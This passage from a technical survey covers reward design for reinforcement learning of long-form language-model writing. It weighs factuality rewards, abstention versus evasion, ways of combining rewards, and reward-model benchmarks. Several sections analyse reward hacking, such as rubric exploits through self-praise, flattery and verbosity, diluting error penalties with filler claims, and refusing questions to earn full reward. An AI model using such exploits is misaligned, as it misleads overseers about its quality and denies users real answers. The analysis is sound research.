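*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls this loss of signal its most frequently repeated failure. It recommends binary rewards only for tasks that are truly pass-or-fail and that the model already completes some of the time. Sampling more answers per prompt can produce more groups with a signal, but a near miss still scores the same as a complete failure. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a related limit in a task where models draw boxes around objects in images. Models trained on a pass-or-fail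 version of the score stopped improving beyond the passing threshold, however many attempts they had, while a model trained on the continuous score kept improving.

Real errors are not independent, so the table probably understates pass rates for topics on which a model is usually accurate. Binary RAR also fails an answer only for contradictions, which made up 2.8% of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 50-claim answer would pass 24% of the time and a 200-claim answer 0.3%.

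Tolerating claims that the evidence doesn't mention creates a different problem in long texts. Eight passages of 512 tokens provide about 4,000 tokens of evidence, but LongWriter-Zero's outputs could run to 14,000 tokens, so most of their claims would probably go unchecked. Retrieving more evidence would expose more errors, but fewer answers would pass.

Binary RAR's experiments do not show how this would work in practice. The researchers trained on ordinary chatbot prompts rather than requests for texts of thousands of words, and before training, the model's biographies averaged only 30 claims. A 2,000-word biography-style report could easily contain 200 claims if it had two per sentence, the rate VeriScore found.

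Each section could get its own verdict. If a report had 20 sections with ten claims each, about 60% of the sections would pass under the table's assumptions, so most groups would contain a useful signal. The report as a whole would then receive a form of partial credit, though one error would still fail a whole section.

### Useful abstention and evasion

When a policy is uncertain, omitting claims that would probably have been wrong is useful, but it becomes evasion if the policy also omits claims it would probably have gotten right. The difference is easiest to see in short questions, where the policy either answers or abstains.

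For a question that the policy would answer correctly with probability p, the reward determines when guessing is worthwhile.

| Reward for correct, "I don't know" and wrong | When answering earns more on average |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Whenever p is above zero |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | When p is above 10% |
| 1, 0, −1 | When p is above 50% |
| 1, 1, 0 (Binary RAR) | Never |

*KARL* (2026) tested the first reward, and the trained models never abstained on any of four question sets. Wang and colleagues (2025) used the second. Binary RAR treats an admission of uncertainty as a pass, so a policy could earn the maximum reward by refusing every question. Again, only the KL penalty discourages this.

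With a moderate penalty, Binary RAR produced useful abstention. Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

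For long answers, a useful test is to count correct and incorrect claims separately. The table gives these counts for Binary RAR and for the 2025 reward that Wang and colleagues used to train Qwen3-4B. The counts in the three rows for Wang and colleagues come from multiplying the average number of claims by the share that was correct.

| Test | Correct claims per answer, before → after | Incorrect or unsupported claims per answer, before → after |
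|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, answers from a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

In biographies, both rewards removed many incorrect claims and few or no correct ones. Binary RAR cut the total number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed close to 8.7. But on LongFact, where about 90% of the original model's claims were already correct, Wang and colleagues' model dropped six correct claims along with two incorrect ones. With a supplied document, it dropped three correct claims for each incorrect one. The same reward therefore led to useful abstention on topics where the model was often wrong, but to something closer to evasion where it was already reliable.

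Test scores can hide this difference because tests treat refusals differently. Wang and colleagues count a long answer with no claims as fully correct. Their Qwen3-4B model refused about 30% of the biography questions, so refusals may make up around two-thirds of the 44% of answers scored as fully correct. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that the test for another method, KnowRL, instead excludes refusals, so KnowRL's score rose automatically when the model declined most of the questions.

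### Choosing which claims to keep

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, offers a more selective approach. It first works out when a writer should commit to a claim. If a true claim is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂, including a claim is worthwhile when its probability of being true is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

The threshold is 90% if a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, and 50% if the harm and good are equal.

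The method teaches a reasoning model to estimate the reliability of each step in its reasoning before it writes the answer:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to a question.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. If the supported share reaches a threshold, the step receives the label "reliable", and otherwise "unreliable".
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening what depends on the others.
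4. The model learns by imitation to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer.

After training, the model estimates the labels without a search. A larger calibrated model then guides smaller models token by token as they train further. Each label is still a pass-or-fail verdict, but an unreliable step affects only the material that depends on it.

*Only Say What You Know* compares this method with its own runs using each kind of reward. The table gives averages over five long-form test sets. F1 is VeriScore's combined score for precision and recall.

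| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Recall | F1 | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| Partial credit (VeriScore) | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibrated generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |
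| Calibrated generation with guidance | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 | – | – | – |

The two rewards performed almost identically. Their F1 scores differed by less than 0.7 points on each of the five models, and neither was consistently ahead. Binary RAR's strongest result also did not replicate. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in this comparison, but had risen from 23.8% to 54.2% in the original experiments.

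The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may not have tuned Binary RAR as carefully as its own developers did. The KL ablation shows how much a small change in β can matter. Both rewards made Llama's answers more complete without making them more precise, which is odd for Binary RAR because it doesn't reward extra claims. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that pass-or-fail scoring is reliably better.

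Calibrated generation raised precision by 10.6 points on Qwen3-8B and 7.5 on Llama, far more than either reward did. The best threshold for calling a step reliable was around 0.4 to 0.5, so the method could keep a step even when half its claims lacked support. Stricter thresholds removed too much useful material. The abstention baseline scored badly partly because F1 gives a score of zero to any answer without supported claims, so a justified refusal scores the same as a completely false answer.

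The calibrated Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter than the original model's. The modest fall in recall may understate how much the shorter answers left out, because an answer with twice the expected number of supported claims could lose half of them with no drop in recall.

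## Combining structure, factuality and other rewards

Developers combine several rewards to discourage both accurate text that is thin and disjointed and well-organised text that is full of errors. GRPO needs a single advantage for each answer, so the way they combine the rewards determines how far strength in one quality can offset weakness in another.

### Sums, averages and thresholds

The simplest method is a weighted sum of the raw rewards:

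R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Chen and colleagues' λ and μ are weights of this kind. In an unweighted sum, the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence, even if developers didn't intend it. If four essays have writing scores between 40 and 60 and factual precision between 0.5 and 0.9, factual precision barely affects the sum.

LongWriter-Zero avoids this by normalising each reward within its group before averaging. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give another reason to normalise separately. Suppose a group has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer fails both. When GRPO normalises the sum, the other answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. With separate normalisation, it gets 0.71 for passing one and 1.41 for passing both. GDPO then rescales the combined advantages across the whole training batch. When a small model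 was trained to use software tools, its accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3% respectively. Liu and colleagues also tested GDPO on mathematics and code, but not on writing.

Normalising each reward separately can still lose the training signal. If every essay in a group is either accurate or well organised but not both, two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards for these qualities cancel exactly. Separate normalisation also magnifies small checker errors, as GRPO does with a single reward.

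Putting rewards on the same scale also doesn't stop three easily earned ones from outweighing accuracy. In the following invented example, essay X is better written but less accurate than essay Y.

| Essay | Writing | Length | Format | Factuality | Average | With a factuality threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the rewards favours X. Giving factuality more than 1.5 times the weight of each other reward would favour Y, but this threshold depends on the number of other rewards. If there were six instead of three, all favouring X in the same way, factuality would need more than 3 times the weight of each.

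Changing the weights can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning model to solve mathematics problems correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. On AIME competition problems, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

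In the last column of the table, the rewards for writing, length and format count only if the checker finds support for at least 90% of an essay's claims. Y passes and X fails, so X keeps only its −1 for factuality. The table sets X's other advantages to zero, whereas Liu and colleagues' version sets the raw rewards to zero before normalising them, which would probably lower X's score further.

A threshold makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. Suppose X was accurate and should have received +1 for factuality, giving it an average of 1, but the checker missed the evidence for several of its claims. With averaging, the mistake lowers X to 0.5, and X still scores higher than Y. With the threshold, X falls to −0.25, and the update makes a good, accurate essay less probable.

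Such mistakes can be common. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of each other, an essay with 50 claims, all true, will miss a 90% threshold 38% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 80% cuts this to about 1%, but lets through essays with more real errors. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that a fully accurate text would usually pass the checker being used.

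### Baichuan-M3's gated penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reverses the priority by penalizing factual errors only once an answer is good in other respects. Baichuan-M3 is a medical language model that the Chinese company Baichuan released in January 2026. Its predecessor was trained with a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each question. Once the predecessor met the common criteria, training pushed it to add rarer clinical details for the remaining points, which increased the risk of false claims.

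An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for false claims:

R = R_task − α × (unsupported claims / all claims)

where R_task is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. The developers identify two ways to exploit this formula. A policy can dilute its errors by adding true but unimportant statements, or avoid the penalty by writing less. Their alternative has five steps:

1. A small language model extracts claims from the answer, and a search agent labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain.
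2. The system groups claims with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group.
3. Each remaining claim receives a salience weight, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer.
4. The factuality penalty is the combined weight of the refuted and uncertain claims, divided by the combined weight of all the claims.
5. The system multiplies this penalty by a gate, g, and subtracts the result from R_task.

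The gate depends on the task reward:

g = σ(10 × (R_task − 0.85) / 0.2)

Grouping prevents an answer from diluting the penalty for unsupported claims by repeating true ones. If two of an answer's ten claims lack support and all claims have equal weight, the penalty is 0.2. Adding a paraphrase of each of the eight true claims would reduce the penalty to 0.11 without grouping, but leave it at 0.2 with grouping. Adding ten new filler claims would still halve the penalty, because they are true and differ from the existing claims.

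The salience weights are supposed to solve this by making errors in core diagnostic statements count more than errors in marginal ones. But similarity to a sentence in the answer is a poor measure of importance. A short filler sentence that makes one claim will match that claim almost perfectly, while a long sentence about a diagnosis may match each of its several claims less well, so the filler could get the higher weight.

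The gate is meant to let the policy learn to give useful answers before the full penalty applies. The table shows how the gate affects answers at two penalty levels.

| Task reward | Gate | Total reward, penalty of 0.05 | Total reward, penalty of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
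| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.751 |

A better answer always earns a higher reward with the smaller penalty. But with the larger one, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 earns more than an equally inaccurate answer with 0.90, so the policy can increase its reward by making the answer worse. This happens near the middle of the gate whenever the penalty is above 0.08. Without fact-aware training, about 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain, so many of its answers may have been near the middle of the gate. A less steep gate would reduce the problem.

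Even so, the method worked well overall. HealthBench, in the next table, grades answers to health questions against rubrics.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |
| Baichuan-M3 without fact-aware training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Fact-aware training nearly halved the rates of refuted and uncertain claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. In a separate comparison, training on the task reward alone raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. The simple penalty lowered the rate but severely reduced the HealthBench score. The full method had a rate of about 3.5% and kept most of the score. This comparison changed the claim weighting and the gate together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

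The final factuality test also used a more careful version of the training checker, with GPT-5 to extract claims and fresh searches for evidence. A different checker would have made the results more convincing. The smaller extractor used in training found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found. The system also reused earlier verdicts for similar claims. This cut external searches by about 85%, but the system could treat two different drug dosages as equivalent.

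*Baichuan-M3* was trained to interview patients. Penalising a whole conversation for repeated questions reduced repetition but made the questioning disjointed. The developers then reduced the reward only for the exchange at fault, multiplying it by about 0.1 for repetition or 0.9 for stiff phrasing. This reduced repetition while keeping the conversation logical. A penalty for repetition in a long report might likewise work better if it applied only to the repeated passage.

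### Using structure to check facts

Discourse structure can also help a fact checker decide where to look. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) studied 3,138 sentences from machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports. Annotators had marked the sentences that were inconsistent with the source document, and Zhong and Litman parsed the summaries into RST trees. Errors were more common in sentences far from the summary's main points. Most kinds of error, such as naming the wrong person or thing, were also more common in sentences with several discourse units.

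Their method, StructScore, starts with an ordinary checker that scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for consistency with the source. It then adjusts the score s in two stages:

s′ = s^(1 + average depth score − sentence's depth score)

s″ = s′^(1 + height of the sentence's own tree)

The depth score is higher for sentences closer to the main point. Peripheral and complex sentences score lower because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. For example, a sentence with an initial score of 0.8, a depth score 0.2 below average and a tree of height 2 ends at 0.45, mostly because of its complexity.

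StructScore also splits the source document at boundaries in its discourse tree, instead of after a fixed number of words, to keep related passages together. The table shows how these changes affected the checker MiniCheck, which Zhong and Litman ran on one summary sentence at a time. The measure is the chance that a consistent summary scores higher than an inconsistent one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

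| Source documents | MiniCheck | With adjusted scores | With tree-based division | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 78.7% | 79.4% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| Government reports | 83.2% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Legal opinions | 61.1% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Groups of news articles | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.8% | 38.5% |

The changes helped with long, continuous documents but made the checker worse than guessing on groups of news articles. The parser could not handle several articles as one text, so Zhong and Litman had to split them first. The division also reduced another checker's result on legal opinions from 73.5% to 59.4%.

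Zhong and Litman designed StructScore for evaluation. If it were used as a reward, a policy could raise its score by writing short, simple sentences, whether or not they were true. Its text would then lose the concessions and explanations that a discourse reward is supposed to encourage. It might be safer to use the discourse tree only to choose which claims to check with a more thorough search, and to base the reward on the evidence.

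Long texts can also contradict themselves, which a checker may miss if it judges each claim separately. Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, address this with a running memory of facts. They build training examples in up to four steps, with up to 2,048 tokens in each:

1. The policy writes four possible continuations of the text.
2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores each one on seven principles.
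3. The same judge compares the continuations with facts from earlier steps and rules out any that conflict with them.
4. The best consistent continuation becomes the preferred one, and another becomes the rejected one.
5. The judge extracts facts from the preferred continuation and adds them to the memory.

If the preferred continuation has a low score, the policy rewrites it using the judge's criticism. DPO then trains the policy on the pairs from each step. This method could catch a contradiction between the beginning and end of a report, which Kim and colleagues' method cannot represent because it builds a separate tree for each segment.

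LongDPO raised the average quality score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 85.1 to 88.3 on a long-form writing benchmark, while ordinary DPO raised it to 85.7. Human annotators found the trained models' texts more consistent than the original models' texts in 61.7% of comparisons and less consistent in 21.6%.

These results do not isolate the effect of the memory. To test that effect, Ping and colleagues measured how accurately a trained model judged whether evidence supported claims in other texts. Its accuracy was 73.7% with the memory and 72.3% without it. The difference is small, and the test measured the model's ability to check claims, not the consistency of its own writing.

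The memory also depends on the judge's own knowledge, which the judge uses to check each fact before storing it, without searching for evidence. If an early section gives a plausible but wrong founding date for a company, the memory could store it and rule out later sections that give the right one.

### Checklists and rubrics for each prompt

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, also give each prompt its own checklist, as Li and colleagues do. They had GPT-4o-mini write 9,271 prompts and about 17 yes-or-no questions for each. In their method, ProxyReward, a language model reads an answer to the prompt and uses it to answer the questions. The reward is the share of questions the model gets right. Guo and colleagues used these rewards to choose pairs for DPO.

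They compared ProxyReward with an LLM judge's general score on ProxyQA, a benchmark that also uses yes-or-no questions, but ones written by people.

| Model | Before training | LLM judge | ProxyReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.0% | 16.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 25.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 23.4% | 30.1% |

The judge made all three models worse. It gave the 3B model's answers an average of 99 out of 100, so its scores hardly separated good answers from bad ones. ProxyReward's gains were modest, and the test closely resembled the training reward. A disorganised list of facts could also score well on both the test and the reward. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and expected answers without outside evidence, so an answer could lose marks for correcting one of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

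*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds its checklists from web pages instead. Its system, RioRAG, searches for pages relevant to each question, extracts short facts from each page, and merges them into one list. The policy reads the same pages before writing its answer. Its reward is the share of listed facts that the answer includes, with a reduction if the answer is too long. Unlike Li and colleagues' checklists, these can include facts that the base model never mentioned, such as John Lennon's connection to Leon Wildes, which would come from a page about Wildes.

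On LongFact, RioRAG's answers included 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 62.8% for a model trained with DPO. RioRAG's score fell to 56.2% without the length reduction, because answers grew longer without covering more, and to 54.7% when a 32-billion-parameter judge replaced the checklist.

RioRAG's reward does not directly penalise false claims, so an invented statistic lowers the reward only if it makes the answer too long. RioRAG still had a lower hallucination rate than the DPO model on another benchmark, 20.9% against 27.8%, perhaps because it learned to rely on the supplied pages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward also omits coherence and readability.

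A rubric can include such qualities alongside facts. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Writer-R1* uses its rubrics both to guide the model's writing and to score it. But a model can still exploit a reward that is split into separate criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity among the common exploits. For example, a model might write that its analysis is comprehensive, which could influence a judge scoring the essay for completeness.

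Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such exploits develop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of those judgments a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

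| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker judge was therefore false. Similarly, on HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

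Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. If a criterion asked for two side effects of a drug, an answer might get full credit for naming one. Mistakes involving partly met criteria made up 36% of the total, and splitting compound criteria into single requirements should help with them.

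A stronger judge did not correct faults in the rubric itself. After training with that judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged overall quality without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that many criteria reward just mentioning something, which encourages longer answers with more claims. Training on a rubric can therefore reduce factual accuracy unless the reward checks for it.

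One response is to change the rubric during training. *Baichuan-M3* used a language model to look for faults in high-scoring answers and propose new criteria, which human experts reviewed. It added only criteria that the policy often violated, and retired each one once violations had almost disappeared. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, though a policy could return to an old fault after the criterion against it is retired.

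### The search for a combined system

A brief literature search found no confirmed system that trains long-form writing on both a discourse reward and a claim-checking reward, though one may exist. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) and FoRAG (2024) are unconfirmed candidates. *OUTLINEFORGE* applies reinforcement learning to scientific writing, which needs both clear structure and factual accuracy. FoRAG is a question-answering system that optimises for factual accuracy, and Wang and colleagues describe it as using detailed rewards for coherence and information gain.

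Among the systems whose rewards are clearly described, *Baichuan-M3* comes closest to rewarding both discourse structure and factual accuracy. It combines claim checking with a rubric that its developers say covers "structural quality", but it has no separate reward for how the parts of an answer relate to each other. Li and colleagues added a general preference reward to their factual rewards to keep answers readable. Kim and colleagues trained on two structural rewards, one after the other, but neither measured accuracy.

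The effect of training on both structure and factuality rewards is still uncertain. Claims that connect facts are hard to confirm, so a policy trained under a strict factuality threshold might keep an argument's headings and connectives but drop the explanations the argument depends on.

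## Testing the reward model before training

However developers combine their rewards, training will push the policy to exploit the faults of every scorer, and some of those faults are easy to find before training. A scorer for long texts should rank a better text above a worse one and lower its score for a false statement wherever the statement appears. Its score should also stay about the same after a change that doesn't affect quality.

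Passing such tests does not guarantee good training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of mostly short answers, describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) reports training runs with two generative reward models that had similar benchmark results. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed in general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following.

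### Ranking long answers

Huang and colleagues published Long-form RewardBench in March 2026 to test how well scorers rank long answers. They report 1,816 items, but the counts for the five tasks add up to 1,584. The tasks are open questions, questions with retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. More than 15 language models wrote the answers.

In the reasoning task, the preferred answer is the one with the correct solution. For the other tasks, language models chose the preferred answers:

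1. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each instruction, with weights adding up to 10.
2. GPT-4o graded each answer on these criteria, and the weighted grades gave a total.
3. The procedure picked one answer at random as the preferred one, along with three that had lower totals.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the preferred answer with each of the others. The item stayed in the benchmark only if the preferred answer clearly won all three comparisons.

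A scorer gets an item right only if it ranks the preferred answer above all three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Reasoning items have only two answers, so guessing would succeed half the time.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a classifier with only 3 billion parameters, had the best overall score, 74.9. GPT-4.1 scored 74.6, and Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter classifier from Ai2 both scored 74.4. With this many items, chance can shift a score by about two points, so these four are practically tied.

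The results for individual tasks are more useful than the overall score. The 3B classifier scored 87.5 on open questions but 57.3 on questions with documents, while the 70B classifier scored 59.7 and 77.5. The overall score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reward model if a developer plans to train a policy on reports with supplied sources.

### Selecting and grading

The generative judges' scores come from showing them all the answers at once and having them pick the best. Huang and colleagues also had the judges grade each answer separately, and most did far worse.

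| Judge | All tasks, selecting | All tasks, grading | Writing, selecting | Writing, grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 53.1 | 78.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 36.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2 | 36.7 | 71.9 | 40.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 29.2 | 72.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 41.1 | 56.9 | 40.3 |

Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. Its overall grading score is 58.9, but its scores on the five tasks average about 73, including 80.0 on writing. If the task scores are right, its score barely dropped.

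The drop matters because GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group, not just a choice of the best one. The selection results therefore overstate how useful most of these judges would be in training. The grading results probably understate it, because the benchmark counts a tie with the preferred answer as a failure. Suppose a judge gives four answers 8, 8, 7 and 6, and the best answer is one of the two with an 8. The benchmark marks this item wrong, but the GRPO advantages would be about +0.9, +0.9, −0.3 and −1.5, which still push the policy in a sensible direction even if they don't separate the top two.

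Developers could instead have the judge compare answers in pairs and count the wins. A group of eight answers takes 28 comparisons, and the order of the answers can affect the verdict. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, swapped the order of the two texts in pairs of creative writing. GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier preference in 46.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0%, but Kimi-K2.6 in only 10.6%.

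Specially trained judges can be even more dependent on format. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained to compare pairs, gave invalid output for 46.7% of the non-reasoning items when grading and 23.3% when selecting from four. It may judge pairs well, but it would be a poor source of GRPO rewards without further work.

### How much the ranking scores show

Long-form RewardBench's labels are its main weakness. Outside the reasoning task, a high score means agreement with GPT-4o's grades and Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons, which may not match what careful readers would prefer. Chen and colleagues warn that this could make the benchmark circular when it tests LLM judges. However, GPT-4o itself selected the labelled answer in only 56.9% of writing items when it worked without the criteria, so having helped produce the labels does not guarantee a model a high score.

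The preferred answers are also longer, averaging 2,779 tokens in the writing task against 2,090 for the others. Huang and colleagues reasonably argue that detail is valuable in long answers, but a scorer that simply prefers longer answers would still do better on the test because of this difference.

The test comparisons are probably also easier than those in training. Many preferred answers came from large commercial models, and most rejected ones came from smaller models. In GRPO, one policy writes every answer in the group, so the differences in quality are usually smaller.

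All the scorers date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no newer results on this benchmark. However, Chen and colleagues tested several newer judges on their own benchmark, LongJudgeBench, released in June 2026. It has 1,944 items from research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, and human experts provided the labels.

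The best result was 67.4%, from Qwen3-Max with reference material. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and instructions exceeded 60%, and guessing between two texts would give 50%. The benchmark counts refusals and inputs that exceed a judge's limit as errors, which accounts for some of the failures.

Creative writing allows a rough comparison between the two benchmarks. The 3B classifier's 78.6 on writing in Long-form RewardBench means it ranked between 79% and 93% of individual pairs correctly. On LongJudgeBench's creative pairs, the judges ranked between 51% and 64% correctly. The scorers were different, and taste in fiction varies, but the gap suggests that agreeing with GPT-4o about clear differences is much easier than agreeing with people about subtle ones.

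Scoring accuracy tended to fall as texts got longer for some research reports, surveys and reasoning, but not for creative writing. Developers should therefore test a scorer on the kind of text they plan to train on, at the length they plan to request.

### Errors in different positions

A reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to miss errors in certain parts of an answer. In Huang and colleagues' test, which inserted matched true and false statements into answers, GPT-4o struggled with longer answers and with errors in the middle, while the classifier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 caught errors best near the end. A parallel version used harmful and harmless statements, and the two versions together had 7,200 pairs of answers.

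Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's pattern comes from its training pairs, which begin with the same instruction and differ only later. The pattern may also arise because such classifiers usually compute the score from the model's internal state at the last token, which may give recent text more influence.

A policy trained against this classifier could learn to write careful conclusions while still inventing dates and figures in its opening background sections. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues did not train a policy against either scorer.

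Scoring a text in sections of about 1,000 tokens might help, since GPT-4o did relatively well at that length. The scorer would then need a separate way to detect contradictions between sections.

The position of an error matters less if the judge cannot recognise it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges that saw only an output found errors with a balanced accuracy of 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5. A judge with the source material found 91.5% of the errors. When the source was organised as links between claims and evidence, a small model that only checks whether a text supports a statement found 92.7%, with a quarter fewer false alarms.

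Rubrics have a similar gap, because a rubric can penalise a wrong number only if its writer thought to include the right one. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 and graded both versions with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. The most common result on each benchmark was a tie. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of 13 kinds of error. Wrong dosages were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, even though the clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment.

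Farrow and colleagues then ran a simplified version of SAFE, the search-based fact checker, on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It extracted and flagged the planted error in about 78% of them, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked whether those flags were correct, so the second figure doesn't separate false alarms from o3's own mistakes. A test for a fact checker therefore needs some texts whose claims people have verified, because a high detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the checker flags correct claims.

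### Scorers that must read long sources

Giving a scorer evidence helps only if it can use that evidence. When a policy writes a report from supplied documents, the scorer may need to read 100,000 tokens of sources as well as the report. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, which tests scorers on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It covers long inputs, whereas the similarly named Long-form RewardBench covers long answers.

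In a preliminary test of four generative models on two tasks, accuracy in choosing between two answers fell below 50%, the level expected from random guessing, once the context reached 4,000 tokens. The models often failed to follow the required output format, and their explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts, so part of the failure had little to do with judging quality. Some models did better on the full benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 65.5% across context lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

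Tang and colleagues improved smaller models with two stages of training. To get reliable labels for long contexts, they gave a strong model only the relevant passages, recorded its verdict, and then added the irrelevant passages back. One stage trained the smaller models to reach the same verdict from the full text. The other trained them to prefer explanations that agreed with their verdicts. Qwen3-8B's average across the six lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, but its accuracy on the short answers of the original RewardBench fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

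### PrefBERT and the cost of a bad scorer

A scorer can also be very small if it has a good answer to compare with. PrefBERT, from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, has 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a new answer together and predicts the new answer's quality. Its training data were about 19,000 such pairs with ratings s from 1 to 5, which became targets between 0 and 1:

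r = (s − 1) / 4

A rating of 4 becomes a target of 0.75. Training minimised the squared difference between the prediction and the target, so PrefBERT learned to score each answer directly, as GRPO requires.

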